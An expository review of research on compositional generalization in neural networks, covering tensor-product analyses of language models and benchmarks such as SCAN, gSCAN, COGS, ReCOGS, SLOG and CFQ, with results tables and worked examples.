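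A formula that counted positions from both ends worked for at least 99.98% of the test lists in each of ten networks. Formulas that counted positions only from the left, or gave every letter the same role, fitted poorly. Giving every letter the same role amounts to a plain sum, which can't distinguish Mary's role from John's. The researchers repeated the analysis with four network designs and three tasks: copying, reversing and interleaving letters. The formula with positions from both ends averaged 97.3% in the worst case and over 99% in the others.

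Two further results make it unlikely that the formula fits only because it is flexible enough to fit anything. A scheme that defined each letter's role by its neighbours fitted worse than one that used its positions from both ends, even though it had 729 roles rather than 21. McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to sort letters into alphabetical order, a task in which the original order is irrelevant, and a formula that gave every letter the same role fitted those networks well.

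For language models, the researchers concentrated on GPT-OSS, an openly available model from OpenAI, and gave it six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. One was to turn active sentences into passive ones, as Chalmers's network had done, but with sentences like "The swimmer who the polite politician advised avoided the accountant near the clever gardener". The researchers replaced the model's vectors for the input, at all 25 layers, with vectors from their formula. The best formula used roles specific to each task, such as "adjective modifying the object", and each word's vector also held information about earlier words. With these replacements, the model scored within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task.

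The model could still work with the formula's vectors without using the parts separately, so the researchers also edited single parts. In the worked example, subtracting Mary-as-subject from "Mary saw John" and adding John-as-subject gives the grid for "John saw John". The researchers made the same kind of edit to GPT-OSS as it processed "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracting "polite" as a modifier of the object and adding it as a modifier of the subject. The model then answered as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model's output changed as predicted 90.3% of the time on average.

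A network could still store "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items. To check this, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to examples that left out certain pairings, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on lists that contained them. The formula can predict the vector for an unseen pairing only if the network builds that pairing in the same way as the others. It beat the best score possible by guessing in every case except transformers that interleave letters and GPT-OSS doing arithmetic.

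The method has limits, most of which its inventors acknowledge. The experimenter has to guess the roles in advance. A short program could do all the tasks perfectly, which isn't true of most uses of ordinary language. The full analysis covers one language model and took over 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. A good fit doesn't identify the exact code, because a formula that counts positions from both ends would also fit a network that counts only from the left. DISCOVER describes the finished vectors without explaining how the network computes them. Yang et al. partly explain the processing in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They identify parts of the attention mechanism that convert words into abstract variables, parts that continue a pattern over those variables, and parts that turn the predicted variable back into a word.

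### Networks that are nearly symbolic

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) say the best evidence that people think in symbols has been that they combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn quickly. Neural networks now do these things comparably well, they argue, so this behaviour no longer shows that human minds use symbols in a way that networks do not. They still think symbolic systems are the right description of the problems that minds have to solve, because people and language models both learn from things that symbolic systems produced, such as grammatical text and computer code. But they think neural networks better explain how minds solve those problems.

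Some of their evidence is anecdotal, such as a language model's ability to write a Shakespearean proof that there are infinitely many primes. They also cite a more careful finding that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a grammatical structure not found in any sentence of its training data. They concede that small changes in spelling or capitalization can still alter a model's answers unexpectedly. Their argument weakens the inference from human behaviour to a classical mind, but it doesn't explain why no speaker has arbitrary gaps. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that the challenge remains unmet.

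McCoy and Lake both co-wrote that article. McCoy's 2026 results give symbols a larger role, since symbols appear in a network's internal processing as well as in the problems it solves. McCoy and colleagues prefer a position Smolensky called limitivism, on which a network approximates a symbol system and would match it exactly only in some ideal limit, such as unlimited training or no noise. They reject the idea that networks simply implement symbol systems.

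McCoy and colleagues infer that the language model's vectors are a noisy version of the structure in the fitted formula. Part of their evidence is that about a tenth of the edits failed. They also trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that a language model assigns to the full stop at its end. On complex sentences, this network succeeded 71% of the time with vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS and 96% of the time with vectors from the formula, though it had never trained on the formula's vectors.

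On Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, this evidence counts most clearly against the claim that parts of a tensor product cannot cause anything, because when researchers changed one supposedly imaginary part, the model's behaviour changed as predicted. The objection that the network merely implements a symbol system is harder to dismiss. A computer with slightly unreliable memory still runs its program, so a classicist can accept every figure in the paper and call GPT-OSS a noisy classical machine. Answering this objection would require showing that the departures from the formula are useful. McCoy and colleagues suspect that they help a network combine rules with statistical judgement, but have not shown it.

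The demand for a law also remains. In the alphabetical sorting task, the same network designs developed structured vectors when the task needed them and unstructured ones when it did not. Fodor and McLaughlin could take this as confirmation that the architecture guarantees nothing. But structure appeared whenever the task required it, in every set of ten networks across four designs. This is a start on the developmental account that Chalmers said was missing, in which systematicity would come from a general learner and a world that rewards it. If that world is mainly text written by people, however, the networks may be inheriting a regularity whose origin in people still needs explaining.

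Structured vectors do not guarantee success with new combinations either. Kim and Linzen's networks, which saw "hedgehog" only as a subject, often failed when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop structured vectors only for combinations it has met. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older system that learns one vector per word, in which king minus man plus woman is close to queen. If "queen" never appeared in the training data, training would never move its vector to the right place and the sum would fail. Their test of unseen pairings does not exclude this, because they withheld those pairings only from the formula, not from the network.

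## What did the SCAN tests show?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about minds, and it gave experimenters little to measure. In 1994 Hadley proposed measuring how far a network's test sentences differ from its training sentences. A weakly systematic network handles new sentences only if every word has occurred in every position during training. A quasi-systematic network can also do this for sentences that contain another sentence of the same structure. A strongly systematic network handles words in positions where they never occurred in training, in both simple and nested sentences.

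On this scale, Chalmers's network for passive sentences was only weakly systematic. A network would need strong systematicity to use "hedgehog" as an object after being trained on it only as a subject. Hadley examined six connectionist systems and concluded that probably none of them had it, although people do. Other researchers soon presented networks that they said met his definition, and he disputed some of their claims.

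Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking eliminative connectionism*, gave a general reason to expect failure. Eliminative connectionists want networks to replace symbols in psychology, not just implement them. He argued that the popular models of this kind cannot extend a universal rule, such as "copy whatever you receive", outside their training space, roughly the range of values their input units took during training.

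Suppose a network must learn to copy four-digit binary numbers, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. Every number in the training set ends in 0. Given 1111, nearly everyone would answer 1111, but a simple network will tend to answer 1110. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. The last input unit was always at 0, so its outgoing weights never moved from their random starting values, while the last output unit learned to stay off. Learning to copy the first three digits does not help with the fourth, because each digit has its own weights.

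Marcus thought an architecture that implements symbol manipulation might avoid the problem. The problem also depends on how a network encodes its input, since a network that used the same weights for all four digits would learn to copy all four at once.

### The commands and their meanings

By 2017 recurrent networks could translate well, even though most of the sentences were new to them. Lake and Baroni built SCAN to find out whether such networks could learn rules. Its commands use 13 words and its responses use six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN and RTURN.

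The verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" can stand alone or take a direction, as in "jump left", and "opposite" or "around" can come before the direction. This gives each verb seven phrases. "Turn" always needs a direction, so it has six. Each of these 34 phrases can stand alone or be followed by "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102. A command is one of the 102 phrases, or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910 commands.

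The meaning of "jump around right twice" builds up as follows:

1. "Jump" means JUMP.
2. "Right" puts a right turn before the action, so "jump right" means RTURN JUMP.
3. "Around" repeats this until the agent has turned a full circle, so "jump around right" means RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP.
4. "Twice" repeats the whole sequence, which gives 16 actions.

The order of the steps matters. If "twice" applied to "jump" first, the agent would jump two times after each turn and the response would have 12 actions. "After" reverses the order of its two phrases, so "jump after walk" means WALK JUMP.

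### Three ways to divide the commands

Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of their recurrent networks and trained each five times. The best overall version was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its running state keeps.

In the random split, the networks trained on 80% of the commands and were tested on the rest. The best network got 99.8% right. The all-round LSTM scored about 93% when it trained on only 4% of the commands, but 54% when it trained on 2% and 5% when it trained on 1%. The 2% training set, with about 420 commands, contained every phrase that occurred in the test, about eight times each on average. A learner with a table of phrases and rules for "and" and "after" would therefore have passed the test. The 1% training set lacked only one of the test phrases, so the LSTM, which scored 5%, needed more evidence than such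 a learner would.

In the length split, the training set contained the 16,990 commands whose responses have at most 22 actions, and the test set contained the other 3,920, whose responses have 24 to 48 actions. The all-round LSTM scored 13.8%, and the best network on this split scored 20.8%. Nearly all the LSTM's correct answers were for the shortest responses in the test, and only when the command had eight or nine words, the same command lengths that had always accompanied responses of 20 or more actions in training. It failed on "jump around left thrice", which has four words and requires 24 actions.

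The networks may have scored poorly because they stopped too early. Lake and Baroni tested this by forcing them to continue until their responses had the correct number of actions. The LSTM's score rose to 23.6% and the best network's to 60.2%, so early stopping was only part of the problem.

The third kind of split leaves commands that combine one action with other words out of training. In the "jump" version, the training set contained "jump" by itself and all the commands without that word, and the test set contained the remaining 7,706 commands. The best network scored 1.2%, and the all-round LSTM scored 0.08%. When Lake and Baroni did the same with "turn left", many networks did well, and the best scored 90.3%.

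Lake and Baroni attributed the difference to the actions in the training responses. The response to "walk left" is LTURN WALK, so a network never trained on "turn left twice" has still produced LTURN in many contexts, whereas JUMP appeared only as the response to "jump". The LSTM's internal vectors for the commands fit this explanation. Lake and Baroni compared the vectors by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine between "run" and "look" was 0.73, but the command closest to "jump" had a cosine of only 0.15 with it.

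In a typical run of the "turn left" test, the LSTM made 45 mistakes, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another phrase. It got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong. A person who made that mistake would not seem to have understood "turn left", so the high score did not come from the rules people would use.

### Is "jump" a fair test?

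Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules from their training data. The networks' failure on the "jump" test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the training data do not show what kind of word "jump" is.

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) note in *Jump to better conclusions* that the training set contains no evidence that "jump" is a verb. It even contains some evidence against this, since JUMP never appears in the responses to the 13,203 commands without "jump". Training on any of these commands lowers the probability of JUMP at every step.

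Someone who hears that "to dax" means to hop knows from the word "to" that it is a verb, and has used thousands of other verbs. These networks had been trained only on SCAN. Lake and Baroni suspected that people would have no trouble with the test, but they did not try it on anyone.

If the networks' only problem were that they could not tell what kind of word "jump" is, a few longer commands containing the word should fix it. When Lake and Baroni added eight such commands to the training set, the network that had done best on "jump" scored 38.3% on the others, and with 32 it scored 88.4%. Bastings and colleagues used a recurrent network with attention and stopped training when its score on a separate set of examples was highest. It scored 12.5% with no added commands, 58.2% with one and 99.6% with 32. These results support the idea that much of the failure was in learning a new word. But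 a learner that needed only to find out that "jump" is a verb should improve faster than this.

The results depended heavily on training. Lake and Baroni trained a network on English and French sentences, including many copies of "I am daxy" and its French translation. It then translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy" correctly. Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own training method and got 70.8% right.

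### Recombining familiar words

Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, accepted that the "jump" failure was arguably more about learning new words than about composition, so they designed splits that test new combinations of familiar words. Their LSTM, the model that performed best overall in the original experiments, scored 98.43% on commands with "jump around right" after training on the same phrase with "walk", "run" and "look". It scored 2.46% when the training set had many commands with "around left" and with "right" but none with "around right".

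In another split, the training set included "jump left" and "jump around right" but no verb followed directly by "right". The network scored only 23.49% even though the test commands were simpler than many of the training commands, so longer responses do not fully explain its failures. This is stronger evidence against the LSTM than the "jump" result, because "left" and "right" work symmetrically in SCAN and the training set contains thousands of examples of that symmetry.

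Loula and colleagues also added training commands with a single verb, such as "look around right", to see how many the network needed before it could handle "jump around right". One verb was enough for almost perfect scores, but the network needed 64 commands with that verb to reach about 70%, and its score peaked at 512. It could transfer a pattern from one verb to another, but only after training on many examples of the whole pattern.

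These were all recurrent networks, and other designs gave quite different results. Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, tested a convolutional network, which slides a small window along the sequence and uses the same weights at every position. Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, tested a standard transformer. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

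| Network | Random split | "Jump" | "Around right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Convolutional network | 100 | 69.2 | 56.7 |
| Transformer | 100 | 3.4 | 97.6 |

The figures for the convolutional network and the transformer are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried many settings and reported the one with the best test score. Even so, the transformer's two scores are hard to reconcile with a general lack of compositional skill. It almost always combined "around" and "right" correctly, though the two had never appeared together in training. But it nearly always failed with a word that had appeared only in isolation. Failing on "jump" therefore does not show that a network cannot recombine what it has learned.

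The convolutional network was right too often to be guessing but not often enough to have learned the rules. Its mistakes were spread fairly evenly across words. Dessì and Baroni first thought that it might have learned some rules and missed others, such as the one for "thrice", but then its mistakes would have clustered around particular words. For example, it got "jump left after walk" right but left out the jump in "jump left after run", and it got "run around right" right but not "walk around right". On the length split, it scored close to 0%.

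*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), a review, treats such results as a sign that networks can generalize widely without being compositional. That description seems right for this network. Its accuracy on "jump" also varied considerably with its initial random weights. The design made success more likely but did not ensure it, which bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about guarantees.

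### Running the task backwards

A high score on SCAN can also be misleading. Bastings and colleagues noticed that a network can produce almost any SCAN response by moving along the command and translating it piece by piece, with some counting for words like "thrice", without having to remember what it has already produced. They tested this by removing the connections that feed a network's previous output into its next step. The networks still scored 100% on the random split, and one type of recurrent network improved from 59.1% to 90.8% on the "turn left" split.

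Bastings and colleagues then reversed the task and called the result NACS. The network receives actions and must produce a command that would cause them. This is harder because several commands can fit the same actions. Four left turns could be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", and a network that has begun with "turn around" must not then add "twice". They counted any command with the right meaning as correct.

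The same type of network scored 99.8% on the random split of NACS with its connections intact and 51.2% with them cut. On "jump", no network scored above 0.3%. Adding 32 longer "jump" commands to the training set, which had nearly solved the problem in SCAN, raised the intact network's score only to 42.0%. The new-word explanation therefore accounts for much of the original failure on SCAN, but not for the failure on NACS. NACS also requires the network to keep track of its own output, so a low score doesn't necessarily show a failure to compose either.

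### Five tests instead of one

SCAN's splits test several abilities at once, though a learner might have some without the others. Hupkes and colleagues designed five tests to separate these abilities, using an artificial language of operations on strings of letters. For example, "repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C. Operations can also nest. In "echo append C, prepend B, A", the innermost operation, "prepend", puts A in front of B, "append" puts the result after C, and "echo" repeats the last letter, which gives C A B B.

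They trained an LSTM with attention, a convolutional network and a transformer, each with settings from earlier work on translation. The first three rows of the table show accuracy in per cent. The next three show how often a network gave the same answer in two situations where the answer should not change, whether or not it was correct.

| Test | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
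| Ordinary test examples | 79 | 85 | 92 |
| Pairs of operations that never occurred together in training | 53 | 56 | 72 |
| More operations than in training | 30 | 31 | 50 |
| Replacing an operation with an equally common synonym | 80 | 95 | 98 |
| Replacing it with a synonym that occurred only in one-operation commands | 60 | 58 | 90 |
| Working out the answer all at once or step by step | 46 | 59 | 54 |
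| Applying the usual rule to exceptions | 68 | 79 | 88 |

Hupkes and colleagues found the drop between the first two rows surprising, because they had designed the language so that a high score would require recombination. They suggest that the networks may have learned frequent pairs of operations as single units. The step-by-step test is consistent with this. In training, operations applied directly to strings of at most five letters, and the LSTM failed completely when the string had six. It had apparently learned to copy only strings of certain lengths.

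The test of exceptions gives the best evidence that the networks had learned rules. Hupkes and colleagues changed the meaning of four pairs of operations, so that every training example with one of these pairs contradicted the general rules. These exceptions were very rare. Early in training, the transformer gave the answer that the rules predict for up to 88% of them, and only later learned the correct answers. Merely storing examples would not explain this error, which resembles a child saying "goed" instead of "went".

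The transformer usually treated a synonym like the original operation even when the synonym had occurred only in the simplest commands, which made up 0.1% of the training set. A plausible reason it succeeded here but failed on "jump" is that the synonym always came with a string to work on, so the examples showed what it did, while "jump" came alone. Hupkes and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about the three designs, since other settings might have changed the scores.

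### Commands about a scene

In SCAN, a command always has the same correct response, whereas in ordinary language, which bottle "the small bottle" refers to can depend on the shelf. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, which places an agent on a grid with circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. The network receives a command and a description of the grid, and must produce the agent's actions. The paper's main network, which combined a recurrent encoder for the command with a convolutional one for the grid, scored 97.7% on a random split.

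The network did badly on most of the other splits. When red squares had never been the target of a command in training, it scored 23.5% on commands about them. When circles of the second-smallest size had never been called "small" in training, it scored 35.0% on scenes in which such a circle was the smallest. Most of those correct answers were probably guesses, because when a command also named a colour, the scene contained two circles of that colour, and the network was right 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from picking one at random.

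The network never succeeded when the target lay to the south-west, although its training included walking south and walking west. Its attention was on the correct square, so it had found the target, but it usually walked all the way in one direction and then failed to turn. With only 50 training examples of "cautiously", which means looking both ways before each step, it scored 4.6%.

The network did succeed in one case that required an inference. Heavy objects need two pushes for each step, and the training set had no commands to push squares of a certain heavy size. It did have commands to pull those squares, which also took two actions per step, and commands to push other heavy shapes. The network scored 92.5% on pushing the squares.

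By 2020 several new methods had raised SCAN scores, but Ruis and colleagues concluded that these methods largely exploited peculiarities of SCAN. They tested one method, which creates extra training examples by swapping phrases that occur in similar contexts. It raised the score on red squares to 78.8% but did not improve any other result, which supports their conclusion for that method. They argued that the other methods would need major changes to work on gSCAN. That is a reason to doubt that those methods are general, but Ruis and colleagues did not test them.

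## Which new combinations are hardest, and how is novelty measured?

SCAN's commands cover a tiny part of how people use English, and its splits have no common scale for comparing how much each test set differs from its training set. Two datasets from about the same time each address one of these problems. COGS uses English sentences and sorts new combinations into 21 kinds. CFQ measures how much the combinations in a test set differ from those in training.

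### From sentences to logical forms

In COGS, a network reads an English sentence and has to write its logical form, a formula that records who did what to whom. The formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake" has four terms:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `*cake(x_4)` | x_4 is the cake |
| `hedgehog(x_1)` | x_1 is a hedgehog |
| `eat.agent(x_2, x_1)` | in the eating event x_2, the hedgehog does the eating |
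| `eat.theme(x_2, x_4)` | in the same event, the cake is what gets eaten |

Each variable stands for a thing or an event, and its number is the position of the corresponding word, counting from zero, so "hedgehog" has x_1, "ate" has x_2 and "cake" has x_4. The asterisk marks a noun that came with "the". The agent of an event is whoever acts, and the theme is whatever the action affects. In the full formula, a semicolon follows each term with an asterisk, and AND joins the others.

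This is the only training sentence with "hedgehog". The formula for the test sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog" is

`*baby(x_1) ; *hedgehog(x_4) ; like.agent(x_2, x_1) AND like.theme(x_2, x_4)`

Many training formulas have this shape with other nouns, so the network only needs to put "hedgehog" in their place. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares lexical generalization in COGS to filling in fixed templates.

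For the best-known structural test, the training set has sentences such as "Noah ate the cake on the plate":

`*cake(x_3) ; *plate(x_6) ; eat.agent(x_1, Noah) AND eat.theme(x_1, x_3) AND cake.nmod.on(x_3, x_6)`

The last term means that "on the plate" modifies the cake. The test moves such phrases from objects to subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". The correct formula has `*cake(x_1)` and `*table(x_4)` for the nouns, `cake.nmod.on(x_1, x_4)` for the modifier, and `burn.theme(x_5, x_1)` for the burning.

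The terms follow the order of their variables, so the modifier now comes before the verb, which never happened in training. The noun next to "burned" is also not its subject, so a network that treats that noun as the subject will output that the table burned.

Of the 21 kinds, 18 are lexical. Some involve verbs. For example, "bless" appears in training only in the active voice and in the test only in the passive. In others, as in SCAN's "jump" test, a word such as "shark" or "Paula" appears in training only by itself. The three structural kinds are modifiers on subjects, longer chains of clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that..."), and longer chains of phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table..."). Both kinds of chain have at most two levels of nesting in training and three to twelve in the test.

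### Lexical and structural scores

Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two kinds of LSTM on 24,155 examples and counted an answer as correct only if every symbol matched. On test sentences from the same source as the training set, the transformer scored 96% and the LSTMs 99%. On the generalization set, which has 1,000 sentences of each kind, the transformer averaged 35%, the left-to-right LSTM 32%, and the bidirectional LSTM 16%. The table shows the accuracy (%) of the transformer and the left-to-right LSTM with one training example of each critical word and with 100.

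| New combination | Transformer, 1 example | Transformer, 100 examples | LSTM, 1 example | LSTM, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active verb used in the passive | 99 | 99 | 48 | 100 |
| Object noun used as subject | 87 | 86 | 51 | 97 |
| Subject noun used as object ("hedgehog") | 31 | 86 | 18 | 91 |
| Name seen only by itself, used as object | 0 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Modifier on a subject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
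| Longer chains of clauses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Longer chains of phrases | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All 21 kinds | 35 | 63 | 32 | 54 |

With one example per word, the transformer averaged about 41% on the 18 lexical kinds of generalization and zero on the structural ones. Accuracy on the lexical kinds ranged from 0% to 99%, so some were as hard as the structural ones. The improvement with 100 examples is not a fair comparison of lexical and structural generalization either, because the extra examples all concerned single words and taught the networks nothing new about structure.

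By 2021 Csordás and colleagues had raised a transformer's overall COGS score from 35% to 81%, mainly by changing how it encodes positions and training it for longer. Its lexical score was then 95%, but its structural scores were still zero. Because 18 of the 21 kinds of test case in COGS are lexical, a network can score 86% overall while getting every structural case wrong.

### Does the notation cause the failures?

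Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) argued in *ReCOGS* that much of the failure came from how COGS writes meanings. Renaming a variable throughout a formula doesn't change its meaning, but COGS marks an answer wrong if it uses a different name. They trained networks on formulas that expressed the same meanings in a different notation, or on extra examples that changed which variables occurred where.

The simplest change was to shorten the variables, which COGS writes as three separate symbols: an x, an underscore and a number. In the training formulas, x follows a comma 44,846 times, while "Emma", the most frequent name, does so 4,279 times, so the networks learned to predict an x even where a name belonged. Removing the x and the underscore raised the transformer's accuracy from 74.4% to 91.9% on names that had appeared only as subjects and now had to be objects. The networks' bias toward x may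 explain why names were harder than common nouns in the original experiments, but shortening the variables made little difference to the structural cases.

Longer chains of clauses also make sentences longer, so their variables can have numbers that never occurred in training. The network's vectors for those numbers are still random at test time. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the variables, which produced long formulas without deeper nesting. After they added up to 3,072 of these, both the LSTM and the transformer handled deeper nesting far better than any published system of comparable design. Length, rather than depth, seems to have caused most of the failure on deeper nesting. This fits Kim and Linzen's error analysis, in which 90.3% of the mistakes on deeper nesting came from networks that stopped writing too early.

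Models took longest to improve on the test of modifiers on subjects. Modifiers in the training set always come late in the sentence, so they always have high position numbers. Wu and colleagues moved some modified objects to the front ("The box in the tent Emma was lent") and inserted the word "um" into some sentences to shift the numbering. Accuracy rose from 0% to 20.5% for the transformer and to 8.7% for the LSTM. They also added phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship", which modify subjects as well as objects. When the formulas used the same modifier symbol for these phrases, accuracy reached 82.7% and 88.7% respectively.

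The last result is striking, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of notation than the others, because the new phrases show the network that subjects can have modifiers, which the original training set left out. The gains from reordering and adding "um" better estimate how much the numbering alone had hurt performance.

ReCOGS, the revised dataset, numbers variables randomly and accepts any consistent renaming of them and any order of terms. On sentences with modifiers on subjects, the LSTM scored 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%. When Wu and colleagues went back to numbering variables by position, both networks did better across the dataset, so the original notation had helped them in some ways and hindered them in others. That notation explains why several scores were exactly zero, and perhaps most of the failure on depth, but a large gap on modifiers remained in ReCOGS.

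### Tagging words and answering questions

Yao and Koller (2022) addressed the same concern in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* by keeping the COGS sentences but changing the task. They used BART and T5, two transformers pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. On the original task, T5 scored 97% on the lexical kinds of generalization, 0% on both modifiers on subjects and longer chains of clauses, and 9% on longer chains of phrases. BART showed a similar pattern.

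They then asked the models only to label each word's part of speech, a task that requires no variables, so variable names cannot explain the errors. T5 scored 98% on the lexical kinds of generalization and between 0% and 4% on the structural kinds. A table that gives each word its most frequent label in training scored at least 92% on every kind. In "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", T5 labelled "on" as a verb, presumably because a verb usually follows a short subject in the training set.

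Yao and Koller trained a small separate network to read grammatical roles from BART's vectors. When its training data included some of the structural sentences, it got all the roles right in 82% to 92% of the remaining ones. When it trained only on the original data, it scored between 0% and 27%. So BART's vectors encoded who did what in the new sentences, but the original data did not teach the small network to read those roles in new structures. This adds to the evidence that structured vectors do not by themselves produce compositional behaviour.

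Answering questions was easier. Given "The cake on the table burned" and a question about what burned, T5 copied the right words every time, and it scored at least 95% on the deeper chains. A shortcut solves the first task, though, because the subject is everything to the left of the verb. Yao and Koller wrote a harder version in which tense determines the structure. In "Oliver said that Noah discovers a boy and slept", the one who slept is Oliver, because "slept" matches the tense of "said". The models trained on three of the four tense combinations and had to identify the words in the inner clause for the fourth. BART scored 37% and T5 16%, although the test sentences were about as long as the training sentences.

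Together with ReCOGS, these results suggest that structural cases were harder for the networks of 2020 to 2023 and that notation was only part of the reason. But all of this evidence comes from one artificial grammar, as Yao and Koller acknowledge, and only three of its 21 kinds of generalization are structural.

### More structures

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extended COGS to 17 structural cases, 14 of them new. Many involve relative clauses. In "Emma saw the dog that Max held", the dog is the theme of both the seeing and the holding, so the variable for "dog" has to appear in both terms. Nothing follows "held", so the network has to infer that its object is the dog. Relative clauses modify direct objects in training and subjects in the test. Other cases put the gap in a new place. For example, the test includes questions like "Who did Emma give the cake to?", while training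 has only questions about subjects and direct objects.

Li and colleagues designed two of the features to separate structure from other causes of failure. The training set has sentences nested up to two levels deep or exactly four, and the test set has sentences nested three levels deep or five to twelve. Length cannot explain a failure at three levels, because the network has trained on longer sentences. The training set also includes 200 modified noun phrases outside any sentence, such as "the cat on the table". These phrases show that modifiers can occur near the beginning of an example, which answers one of Wu and colleagues' objections to COGS.

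Li and colleagues tested transformers on SLOG, including some pretrained on ordinary text, and the best scored 40.6% on the generalization set. A parser with grammatical structure built in, which had scored 98% on COGS, reached 70.8%, partly because its design could not represent some of the gaps. The transformers tended to repeat fragments of formulas common in training and to connect verbs to nearby nouns when the right ones were further away. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) still calls SLOG the standard evaluation of structural generalization.

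SLOG can detect, for example, that a system handles relative clauses in objects but fails on them in subjects, though it can't measure how often such failures would matter in use. Li and colleagues chose the cases because simpler structures are more common than complex ones in ordinary language, and some of the test sentences have twelve levels of nesting, which is more than people can follow.

### Measuring novelty with a number

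In COGS, a combination either appeared in training or did not. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) instead treats novelty as a matter of degree. Its dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 English questions, mostly about films, such as "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" The network has to translate each question into a database query that would retrieve the answer.

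A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used for each one. Keysers and colleagues call the individual rules atoms and the combinations of rules compounds. In their view, a good test keeps the frequencies of atoms in training and test as similar as possible while making the frequencies of compounds as different as possible, so that unfamiliar words or rules can't explain a model's failure.

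To measure the difference between two sets of frequencies, they use

divergence = 1 − Σ pᵅ q¹⁻ᵅ

where p is an item's share of the training set, q is its share of the test set, and the sum runs over all items. The result is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have nothing in common. For atoms α is 0.5, which treats the training and test sets alike. For compounds it is 0.1.

A toy dataset illustrates the formula. It has two verbs, "directed" and "produced", and two films, which combine to make four questions. The table gives each question's percentage share of a test set and of two possible training sets.

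| Question | Test set | Training set A | Training set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed *Inception*? | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Who produced *Goldfinger*? | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Who directed *Goldfinger*? | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Who produced *Inception*? | 45 | 5 | 0 |

The atoms are the two verbs and the two films, and each pairing of a verb with a film is a compound. Each atom makes up a quarter of the atoms in each of the three sets. The sum for atoms is 4 × 0.25^0.5 × 0.25^0.5 = 1, so the atom divergence is 0.

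For training set A, each of the first two questions contributes 0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9, or about 0.062, and each of the last two contributes 0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9, or about 0.361. The sum is 0.85, so the compound divergence is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. For training set B, each of the first two contributes about 0.063 and the last two contribute nothing, so the divergence is 0.87.

The pairing frequencies in training set A are almost the reverse of those in the test set, but the divergence is low because every pairing occurs at least occasionally. With α at 0.5, the two divergences would have been 0.40 and 0.68. Keysers and colleagues chose 0.1 because they thought that whether a compound occurs in training matters more than how often it does. The full calculation also includes larger combinations of rules and gives less weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside a larger one.

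They built splits with a range of compound divergences, holding atom divergence at or below 0.02, and trained an LSTM with attention and two kinds of transformer on about 96,000 questions. On random splits, the three networks scored between 97.4% and 98.5%. On the splits with the highest compound divergence, about 0.7, they scored between 14.9% and 18.9%. In between, accuracy fell as compound divergence rose. Differences in compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for 11% to 22%.

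The same method applied to SCAN gave a similar result. Accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2, then declined, and at the maximum divergence no network averaged more than 6.1%. The networks' most common mistake on CFQ was to leave out part of the question. For example, the best network ignored "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", where M3 stands for a person's name.

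*-CFQ* (2020) notes that the link between divergence and accuracy also holds for networks designed for compositional generalization. Compound divergence is therefore useful for comparing tests, but it does not identify what makes a test difficult for a network. Kim and Linzen objected that a high-divergence split need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. A compound can also occur in both the training and test sets, whereas the critical combinations in COGS never occur in training. In the high-divergence splits of CFQ, at most 8% of the query patterns in the test set had occurred in training, and the test questions were longer on average than the training questions. These splits therefore probably contain much structural novelty, mixed with other kinds in unknown proportions.

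### Does the training data settle the answer?

In the toy language, the training examples did not determine the right answer for "dax twice". Wu and colleagues raise the same problem about modifiers on subjects. A learner that has seen modifiers only on objects could reasonably conclude that they belong only there, since many languages treat subjects and objects differently in other ways, such as case endings. COGS also leaves out verbs that are exceptions to a pattern, such as "donate", which allows "Emma donated the book to the museum" but not "Emma donated the museum the book". It therefore rewards a learner for extending every pattern and never penalizes it for extending one too far.

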